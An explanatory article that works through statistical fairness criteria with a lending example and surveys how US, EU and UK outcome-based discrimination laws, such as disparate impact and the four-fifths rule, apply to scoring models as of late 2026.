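# Can a single deployed model satisfy every outcome-based fairness mandate?

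## What do outcome-based mandates and statistical fairness criteria ask of a model?

Employers, lenders and landlords use statistical models to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a lease. Anti-discrimination law covers these decisions in many countries, and part of that law consists of outcome-based mandates, which judge a decision procedure by its effects on protected groups and do not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. A protected group is made up of people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. The best-known statute with such a mandate is Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment.

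Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed dozens of criteria for checking whether a model treats groups fairly. Most compare a rate, such as the approval rate or the error rate, across groups. Several of the most natural criteria cannot all hold when the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs. Whether this mathematical conflict is also a legal one depends on what each law measures.

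### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer rejects applicants because they are women. Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall. The rule doesn't mention sex, and the employer may never have thought about women, but the rule excludes far more women than men.

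The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965 the Duke Power Company openly confined Black employees at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require new hires outside the labor department to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. The court of appeals found no discriminatory purpose in these requirements, but the Supreme Court held that the company could be liable without one. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII also bars practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. Those figures describe the state, not the company's own applicants.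 Employees without a diploma were already doing the jobs satisfactorily, and the company had no evidence that the diploma measured anything the work needed.

Burger was also explicit that Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications. A disparity puts the employer to the trouble of justifying the practice, and the case turns on what happens next. Congress wrote the procedure into the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* in 1991, and a claim now runs in three steps:

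1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

In the stockroom example, the employer might answer that workers have to reach the top shelves, and the applicants might reply that workers could use step stools. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, lists the same three steps, though under its interpretation only irrational or arbitrary practices would fail them.

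Keeping race and sex out of the data prevents the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but it does little about disparate impact, because other features carry the same information. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a slight correlation with being female when the chapter was written. One such feature is almost no help in inferring a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many of them, and a model trained on it can end up making much the same decisions as a model trained with the protected trait included.

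### Scores and decisions

Most of these models output a score rather than a decision to approve or refuse. For a loan, the score might be the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The deployer (the company that uses the model to make decisions, as opposed to the developer that builds it) then picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it.

The threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a lender earns g on a repaid loan and loses c on a default. Lending to someone who repays with probability r is profitable on average when r·g > (1 − r)·c, which simplifies to r > c/(g + c). If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the lender should approve applicants whose probability of repaying is above 75%.

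A score has an approval rate and a rate of wrongful refusals only once someone sets a threshold, and different thresholds give different rates from the same score. Some fairness criteria therefore apply to the score and others to the decision, and people who have different kinds in mind can easily misunderstand each other. In practice, the decision may depend even less directly on the score because, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, a score is often just one input to a larger process that includes a human.

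In a simplified example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and its model gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. In both groups, 80% of applicants with the high score would repay, as would 20% of those with the low score. The groups differ only in how many applicants get each score, with 600 high scorers in A and 400 in B. The lender approves only the high scorers, which is the most profitable policy as long as a default costs more than a quarter of what a repaid loan earns and less than four times as much.

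| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, approved | 480 | 120 | 320 | 80 |
| Low score, refused | 80 | 320 | 120 | 480 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 440 | 560 |

In the example, the lender knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A real lender never finds this out, so it would have to estimate the middle row.

### The criteria, in words and symbols

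Write G for an applicant's group. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not, let Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves and Ŷ = 0 if it refuses, and let R be the score. The expression P(Y = 1 | G = A) then means the share of group A who would repay; whatever stands after the bar picks out the people under consideration. Four rates do most of the work:

- The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true, here the share who would repay: P(Y = 1 | G).
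- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision: P(Ŷ = 1 | G).
- The true-positive rate is the share approved among those who would repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G).
- The false-positive rate is the share approved among those who would default: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G).

Here, "positive" means repayment and approval, but the term can mean something different in other sources. Many credit models treat default as the positive outcome because they are built to detect it, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

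Demographic parity (some authors say statistical parity) requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

This formula does not include the outcome Y, so an auditor can check demographic parity from decisions alone, without relying on data about who turned out to be creditworthy. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a company could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also note that it rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. For example, a lender who knew exactly who would repay, and lent to exactly those people, would violate demographic parity by approving 56% of group A and 44% of group B.

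Hardt and his coauthors proposed equalized odds instead, which requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Under this criterion, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, and the same holds among people who would default. Perfect prediction always satisfies it. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the true-positive rates to match. Critics object that when base rates differ, the best available imperfect predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so enforcing equality makes predictions for some group worse than they could be. *Classification* defends the criterion on the grounds that unequal error rates at least show who bears the burden of the model's mistakes. A deeper worry is that the outcome Y may itself be a product of past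 injustice, and I don't think rearranging the formula helps with that.

Predictive parity starts from the people the lender approved and requires that the same share of them turn out well in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

If approved borrowers in B repaid far more often than approved borrowers in A, the lender may have held B to a stricter standard. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives this form of the definition for a tool that predicts reoffending.

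Calibration within groups applies to the score, before anyone sets a threshold. Among people with the same score, the outcome must occur at the rate the score states, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

If a model is calibrated within each group, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of repayment in every group. Kleinberg and his coauthors point out that if 0.8 meant 90% in one group and 70% in the other, anyone using the score would have a reason to treat equal scores differently by group. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often produces calibration without any special effort, provided the model can work out group membership from the other features.

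A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose a lender approves 400 people in each group, some with a score of 0.9 and some with 0.7. In group A, 300 have the higher score and 100 the lower, so 85% repay. In group B, the counts are reversed, so 75% repay. Each score is accurate in both groups, but the repayment rates among approved borrowers differ. This cannot happen with only two scores and a threshold between them, as in the main example, because all approved borrowers then have the same score.

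### The lender's results

In the table below, accuracy is the share of decisions that either approve someone who would repay or refuse someone who would default.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 560 of 1,000 = 56% | 440 of 1,000 = 44% | |
| Selection rate | 600 of 1,000 = 60% | 400 of 1,000 = 40% | Demographic parity fails |
| Accuracy | 800 of 1,000 = 80% | 800 of 1,000 = 80% | |
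| Repayment among those approved | 480 of 600 = 80% | 320 of 400 = 80% | Predictive parity holds |
| Repayment among high and low scorers | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Calibration within groups holds |
| True-positive rate | 480 of 560 = 85.7% | 320 of 440 = 72.7% | Equalized odds fails |
| False-positive rate | 120 of 440 = 27.3% | 80 of 560 = 14.3% | Equalized odds fails |

A table much like this one was at the centre of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's reanalysis of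 6,150 of the records supports both claims. In those records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ, a tool that satisfies predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, observes that the two sides disagreed about how to measure bias and hardly at all about the data. The same difficulty arises in lending, hiring and housing, and for human decision-makers too.

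The lender could argue that it applies one cutoff to everybody, that the score is equally reliable in both groups, and that approved borrowers repay equally often in both. An applicant in B who would have repaid might object that the lender refuses more than one in four such people in B but only one in seven in A. The lender's errors in the other direction also favour A, where applicants who would default get loans almost twice as often as in B.

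A lawyer would probably start with the selection rates. Dividing B's rate by A's gives an impact ratio of 0.67. In employment cases, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But this model belongs to a lender, and the federal consumer credit regulator stopped recognising disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in July 2026. Courts may not agree with the regulator, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Even where the doctrine plainly applies, a low ratio meets only part of the first step of a plaintiff's case. Satisfying demographic parity does not by itself make a model lawful either, as the teaching text *Group Fairness Metrics* explains.

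The lender's model has the same accuracy in both groups, passes two of the four criteria, and fails the other two. Is it fair, and would a court or regulator accept it?

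## Which laws judge a model by its outcomes today?

The type of loan and where the applicants live determine whether anyone can challenge the lender's approval rates of 60% and 40%. If the loans are mortgages, a refused applicant can sue under the Fair Housing Act. If they are car loans, the main federal statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a court may not accept a claim based on effects. An applicant in New York can rely on state law in either case.

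Much of this patchwork is recent. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The order told agencies to give such cases low priority and revoked presidential approval of some older regulations. Agencies can rewrite their own rules and decline to bring cases, but a president cannot repeal a statute, so anyone who already had a right to sue keeps it. The order has therefore changed most where only an agency could enforce the mandate.

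A plaintiff who sues for discrimination under the Constitution has to allege intentional discrimination, so every outcome-based mandate in the United States is based on a particular statute.

### Employment

Title VII provides the firmest legal basis for judging a model by its outcomes, because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into its text in 1991. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, cannot remove that liability by changing its regulations, as the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes. The EEOC can, however, stop bringing disparate-impact cases. Its current enforcement plan gives priority to disparate treatment and cuts reliance on disparate impact as far as possible.

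Private plaintiffs can still sue. A rejected applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but the agency does not have to agree with the claim. Money may be the larger obstacle, because a plaintiff who proves disparate impact under Title VII cannot collect the damages available for intentional discrimination. The usual remedies are back pay and a court order to change the practice, and one person's back pay seldom justifies an expensive statistical case. A screening model that rejects thousands of people by the same method is a better target because the applicants can sue together, as they have in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a maker of hiring software.

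Courts have also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts hiring criteria that screen out disabled people. However, Congress expressly barred disparate-impact claims based on genetic information. An employer could therefore face a disparate-impact claim over a model's effect on older applicants, but not over its effect on carriers of a particular gene.

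The detailed instructions for measuring a disparity are in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, rather than in the statute. They contain the four-fifths rule, explain how an employer can validate a test (show that it relates to the job), and require employers to keep records of how each selection procedure affects different groups.

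The government handled these guidelines inconsistently in 2026. On June 9, a Justice Department opinion concluded that they were unlawful. Fifteen days later, the White House office that reviews regulations renewed its approval of their record-keeping requirements, without change, until June 30, 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, traces the renewal to a request the Biden administration published in October 2024, which drew no public comments. At the start of July, the EEOC announced plans to rescind the guidelines in two rulemakings, one for the interpretive parts and one for the record-keeping requirements.

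The federal government has already dropped the guidelines for its own hiring. OPM (2026), the federal personnel office, removed all references to them from its regulations, citing the Justice Department's opinion. NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), dates the change to July 31 and expects it to have limited practical effect on private employers. Federal agencies must still use selection procedures that relate to the job.

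The rescission was not yet final for private employers in October 2026. By then the EEOC had sent its proposal to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The existing requirements stay in effect until the new rules take effect.

A completed rescission would not change the three steps of a Title VII claim, and the four-fifths rule has never bound courts. Losing the records could matter more, because an applicant who suspects a screening model of discrimination knows only about their own rejection and needs the employer's data to calculate any group's selection rate. Seyfarth notes that the record-keeping rules, together with an annual workforce report called the EEO-1, have given employers their legal basis for asking applicants and employees about race and sex.

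The EEO-1 may disappear too. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending it (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Since 1966 companies with at least 100 employees have had to report how many men, women and members of each racial group work in each of ten broad job categories. The EEOC argues that it does not need the figures to enforce the law, that collecting them is a burden, and that the requirement may encourage discrimination. The report could show an outsider where to investigate, but it was always weak evidence about a hiring model because it counts a company's employees and not the applicants it rejected.

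In October 2026 the agency also voted to rescind 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) describes that guidance as a set of best practices for employers. Background checks are a common target of disparate-impact claims because arrest and conviction rates differ by race, and plenty of hiring software includes them. Employers who run these checks face the same risk of private suits as before, with less official advice on how to reduce it.

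### Housing

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin or familial status (mainly, having children at home). Its text does not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

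The Inclusive Communities Project, a nonprofit that helps low-income families in Dallas find housing, had sued over how Texas distributed tax credits for low-income developments. It argued that the state kept the area segregated by approving too many credits in mostly Black parts of the city and too few in white suburbs. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion relied on a phrase in the Act that makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The majority read those words as covering an action's consequences as well as its motive.

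The same opinion made the claims hard to win. A plaintiff must identify a specific policy and show that it causes the disparity, and a statistical imbalance alone is not enough. The nonprofit lost when the case went back to the trial court.

A scoring model might make the causation requirement easier to meet, since the score is a single identifiable practice that applies to everyone. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers challenged a company's tenant-screening score. A federal judge in Massachusetts allowed their disparate-impact claim to proceed in 2023, and the company settled the following year, so no court decided whether the score was lawful. The case still shows that private plaintiffs can obtain a settlement over a model without a federal agency bringing the case.

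The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has regulations on how to prove such a claim, and they have changed with the party in the White House. The 2013 version confirmed that the Act covers discriminatory effects and set out who must prove what (HUD, 2026). In 2020 the first Trump administration replaced it with a version that was harder on plaintiffs and gave defendants a new defence for some predictive models. A federal court blocked that version before it took effect. HUD then reinstated the 2013 standard from May 1, 2023 (HUD, 2023).

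On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to repeal the regulations altogether and leave the standards to the courts. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) gives February 13 as the deadline for comments. The reinstated standard will remain in the regulations unless HUD adopts a final rule removing it.

Repeal would not affect *Inclusive Communities*, so renters and buyers could still sue, but they would lose a single national statement of the test. Before 2013, federal appeals courts had developed their own versions, which differed on who must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A company using one tenant-screening model in thirty states would need to know which version each court applies.

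### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Neither this Act nor the Fair Housing Act mentions disparate impact. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Fair Housing Act covers it, but has never ruled that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does. For decades, the basis for applying disparate impact to credit was Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act, which cited the Act's legislative history as evidence that Congress wanted the "effects test" from *Griggs* to apply to credit.

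The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that language in a rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21. The rule instead states expressly that the Act does not provide for an effects test. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Bureau relies mainly on the Act's text, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and finds no reference to effects in those words. The Bureau considers the legislative history too weak to support the old reading. It also raises a constitutional concern that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims may start to balance their approvals by race.

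The textual argument is serious, because the majority in *Inclusive Communities* found liability for effects in the words "otherwise make unavailable", and the credit statute has no obvious counterpart. Defenders of the old reading can answer that the effects test was in Regulation B for about half a century and that Congress amended the Act several times in that period without objecting. The courts have not settled the matter. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes, so a judge does not have to accept the Bureau's view. Applicants can still sue under the Act and ask a court to reject that view.

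Under the rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if a creditor uses it as a proxy for a protected trait and designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of that trait. This covers a lender who picks postcodes to avoid Black borrowers, but not a model that reconstructs race from hundreds of innocuous features when nobody meant it to. Unintended reconstruction is the more likely problem with machine learning.

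The rule also narrowed Regulation B's ban on discouraging people from applying, which used to cover acts and practices, including choices about where to open branches or advertise, and now covers only spoken or written statements and images. The Bureau also barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups that have had trouble getting loans.

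On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts over all three changes. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced the case for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. Earlier, 21 state attorneys general told the CFPB that its changes on disparate impact and discouragement would violate the statute that governs federal rulemaking.

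A lender that stopped monitoring its model because of the CFPB rule would take a considerable risk. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages. Courts and state agencies have read New York's and Illinois's own fair lending laws to allow disparate-impact claims. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator wrote to remind the companies it supervises that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state.

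### Federally funded programs

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. It covers most hospitals, school systems, universities and transit agencies, and therefore the models they use to rank patients or flag struggling students.

The executive order has changed this area the most. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact. The Court left open whether agencies could write and enforce disparate-impact rules for the organisations they fund, and for years many agencies did so. The Education Department, for instance, urged schools in 2014 to avoid disparate impacts in discipline, and in 2023 it began investigating whether preferences for the children of alumni had a disparate impact in university admissions.

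The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. Other departments followed:

- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department did the same in July. It will now treat a school policy that falls harder on one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
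- The Department of Health and Human Services ended its use of disparate impact under Title VI through a final rule, also in 2026, which is the subject of KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

With these rules gone, a patient who thinks a hospital's model ranks Black patients too low for extra care can still allege intentional discrimination under Title VI, but would need another law for a claim based on the model's effects. The Rehabilitation Act separately covers disability discrimination in federally funded programs, but no court has conclusively decided whether it supports disparate-impact liability.

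### State law

States have moved in both directions. In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general jointly issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office) to counter the impression that disparate impact is no longer law. They argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite Acts of Congress or use orders and memoranda to change state law. The guidance creates no new duties, so it is useful to a deployer mainly as a list of states whose attorneys general have said they intend to enforce existing ones: California, Delaware, Hawaiʻi, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Vermont and Washington.

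New Jersey did not sign, although it has some of the most detailed rules in the country. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact regulations in December 2025 under the state's Law Against Discrimination. They apply to employment, housing, credit, contracting and places open to the public, and specifically address automated hiring tools. People who believe a decision has harmed them can complain to the Division or go to court.

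California took a narrower approach. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have applied the state's existing discrimination law to automated-decision systems, including software that only helps a human decide. Employers must keep the related data for four years. The regulations do not require bias testing, but whether an employer tested, how well, and what it did about the results can count as evidence in a discrimination case. The state's Civil Rights Department enforces the rules, and employees can sue after getting a notice from the department. California also has a separate discriminatory-effects test for housing.

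Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, to bar employers from using AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal if it "has the effect" of subjecting employees to discrimination on a protected ground. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment does not spell out a business-necessity defence, so the courts will have to decide how much of the familiar three-step procedure applies. Complaints go first to the state's Department of Human Rights.

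Colorado went furthest, but it replaced its law before the duties took effect. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", defined to include both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact. Deployers would also have had to carry out impact assessments, and only the attorney general could have enforced the duties. The legislature postponed the Act to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, after the AI company xAI challenged the Act in court, Colorado replaced it with a disclosure law that contains no anti-discrimination duties. Colorado's general civil rights laws still apply to decisions that software makes, but no state statute now requires developers to look for disparities in advance.

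Cities can add requirements as well, and New York City already obliges employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law prohibits indirect discrimination for the same purpose. Under the EU's equality directives, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The organisation can defend the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives set no numerical threshold for disadvantage. Because the test is whether a practice "would put" people at a disadvantage, a claimant doesn't always need figures on people it has already harmed.

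The scope of EU equality law depends on the protected trait. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to employment, education, social protection, and goods and services, including housing. EU law on sex discrimination covers employment and most goods and services. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, the general EU directive covers only employment. A credit model that disadvantages one ethnic group therefore falls under EU equality law, while the same disadvantage for older borrowers is mostly left to national law. Claimants sue in national courts, and every member state has an equality body that can assist them.

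In Great Britain, section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 uses much the same definition and permits the practice if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Northern Ireland has separate legislation. Workers bring claims in employment tribunals, and customers and tenants go to the civil courts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate and support cases. Section 149 of the Act requires public authorities to consider how their decisions affect equality.

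In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants did not have to explain why a test disadvantaged their group. Civil servants had to pass the test to qualify for promotion, and the pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, a gap nobody could explain. The claimants needed to show only that the test put the group at a disadvantage and that it had disadvantaged them individually. Someone rejected by a model could presumably rely on the same reasoning without knowing how the model works.

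The EU's AI Act applies earlier in a model's life. Developers of high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment and for scoring individuals' creditworthiness, must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act does not set an acceptable size of disparity. Its list of high-risk uses does not include private tenant screening.

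These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring and credit tools. National market surveillance authorities will enforce them, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A rejected applicant who wants compensation for discrimination will still have to use the national laws that implement the equality directives.

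### The mandates side by side

| Mandate | What is compared | Who enforces | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US, employment) | How a practice affects groups by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, often through selection rates | Applicants and employees; the EEOC, which now gives these cases low priority | In force; the EEOC is seeking to rescind the 1978 guidelines |
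| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (US) | Effects on workers aged 40 and over | Applicants and employees; the EEOC | In force |
| Fair Housing Act (US, housing and mortgages) | Effects of a specific policy on access to homes or home loans | Renters, buyers and borrowers; HUD; the Justice Department | In force under *Inclusive Communities*; HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its effects rule |
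| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US, credit) | Approvals and loan terms across groups, if the Act covers effects at all | Private plaintiffs can try; the CFPB rejects the theory | Disputed; CFPB rule effective July 21, 2026, lawsuit filed October 29 |
| Title VI (US, federally funded programs) | Effects by race, color or national origin, where an agency's rules still cover them | Funding agencies only | Justice, Transportation, Education and Health have withdrawn |
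| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | Effects in employment, housing, credit, contracting and public accommodations | Division on Civil Rights; private plaintiffs | In force since December 2025 |
| California employment regulations | Effects of automated and other selection practices | Civil Rights Department; private plaintiffs | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | Effects of AI in employment decisions | Department of Human Rights; private plaintiffs | In force since January 2026 |
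| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Unlawful differential treatment or impact from high-risk AI | Attorney general only | Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect |
| EU equality directives | Particular disadvantage to a protected group | Private claimants in national courts; equality bodies | In force |
| Equality Act 2010, section 19 (Great Britain) | Particular disadvantage to a protected group and to the claimant | Private claimants; Equality and Human Rights Commission | In force |
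| EU AI Act, bias duties | Biases in data that could lead to unlawful discrimination; no set measure | Market surveillance authorities | Legislators agreed to postpone to December 2, 2027 |

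## Which statistical criterion does each legal test correspond to?

None of these laws mentions demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration. A US claim depends on whether there is a disparity, whether it is justified and whether a less discriminatory alternative is available, so a developer has to work out what a court or agency would calculate to answer each question. The calculations differ enough that the same model can do badly on disparity and well on justification, as the lender's does.

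### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A plaintiff usually begins by comparing groups' selection rates. This step corresponds to demographic parity, except that the law tolerates some difference between the rates.

Selection rates have a practical advantage in court because they don't require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which an employer, like the lender, never learns. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, add that selection rates are unaffected by biased outcome data. If supervisors underrate women, any measure that relies on their ratings treats the ratings as correct, while a comparison of hiring rates does not use them. However, a model can pass a selection-rate test without predicting anything, for instance by picking applicants at random.

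The best-known tolerance is the four-fifths rule. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace it to California guidance from 1972 but find no official explanation for the 80% figure. According to an anecdotal account of the drafting, some of those involved wanted a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff had no practical way to run one, so the drafters settled on a simple ratio and chose 80% as a compromise between those who favoured 70% and those who favoured 90%. Federal agencies put the rule in the Uniform Guidelines in 1978, when the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to pick the serious ones.

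The agencies' questions and answers on the Guidelines describe the rule as "not intended as a legal definition". The Supreme Court has called it no more than a rule of thumb, and appeals courts have declined to treat it as decisive. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

Watkins and Chen worry mainly about how computer science has used the rule. Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" whenever the ratio was 0.8 or less, and popular fairness software adopted that definition. A developer who runs the software gets a figure labelled with the name of a legal doctrine, although nobody has asked what caused the disparity or whether the company can justify it. The rule hasn't spread to other areas of law in the same way. Federal lending regulations don't use it, so the lender's ratio of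 0.67 has no official meaning, even as a rule of thumb.

### Statistical and practical significance

The ratio ignores how many people applied. Courts therefore tend to rely on tests of statistical significance, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. A common version divides the gap between two selection rates by its standard error:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

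Here p_A and p_B are the selection rates, p is the rate for both groups together, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. A z of about 2 corresponds to the conventional 5% level, meaning that if both groups had the same underlying chance of approval, about one sample in twenty would show a gap that large. For the lender, z is 0.2/0.0224, or 8.9. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in a billion billion samples. A smaller lender could have the same ratio and much weaker evidence against it:

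| Applicants per group | Approved in A | Approved in B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 8.9 |

With ten applicants per group, one fewer approval in A and one more in B would give parity. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women with one that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The larger firm's disparity is better evidence, but with a z-score of 1.6 it is still not significant at the 5% level.

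Scoring models more often raise the opposite problem, because they process so many people that even small differences can be statistically significant. If a lender with 20,000 applicants in each group approved 50% of one and 49% of the other, z would be 2.0 and the impact ratio would be 0.98. Some courts therefore also consider practical significance.

Tobia explains in *Disparate Statistics* that "practical significance" covers two questions. The first is whether the evidence supports the claim that the practice caused a disparity, and the second is whether the disparity is big enough to matter. Courts disagree about the second. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about a drug test for police officers, the First Circuit accepted a difference of one percentage point, whereas in 1993 the Fifth Circuit had dismissed 4.5 points as trivial. Tobia cites a count in which six federal appeals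 courts favour a practical-significance test, three oppose it and three have no clear precedent, though some of the six may have had only the first question in mind.

Tobia argues that no disparity is too small for this step, and that judges should consider its size when the employer tries to justify the practice. That reading fits the statute, which sets no minimum, but it would let plaintiffs challenge almost any model with enough applicants. The lender's 20-point gap would probably be large enough for any of these courts.

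The size of a disparity also depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. A second employer hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants. Its ratio of 0.81 passes, although its gap is 17 percentage points and the first employer's is half a point.

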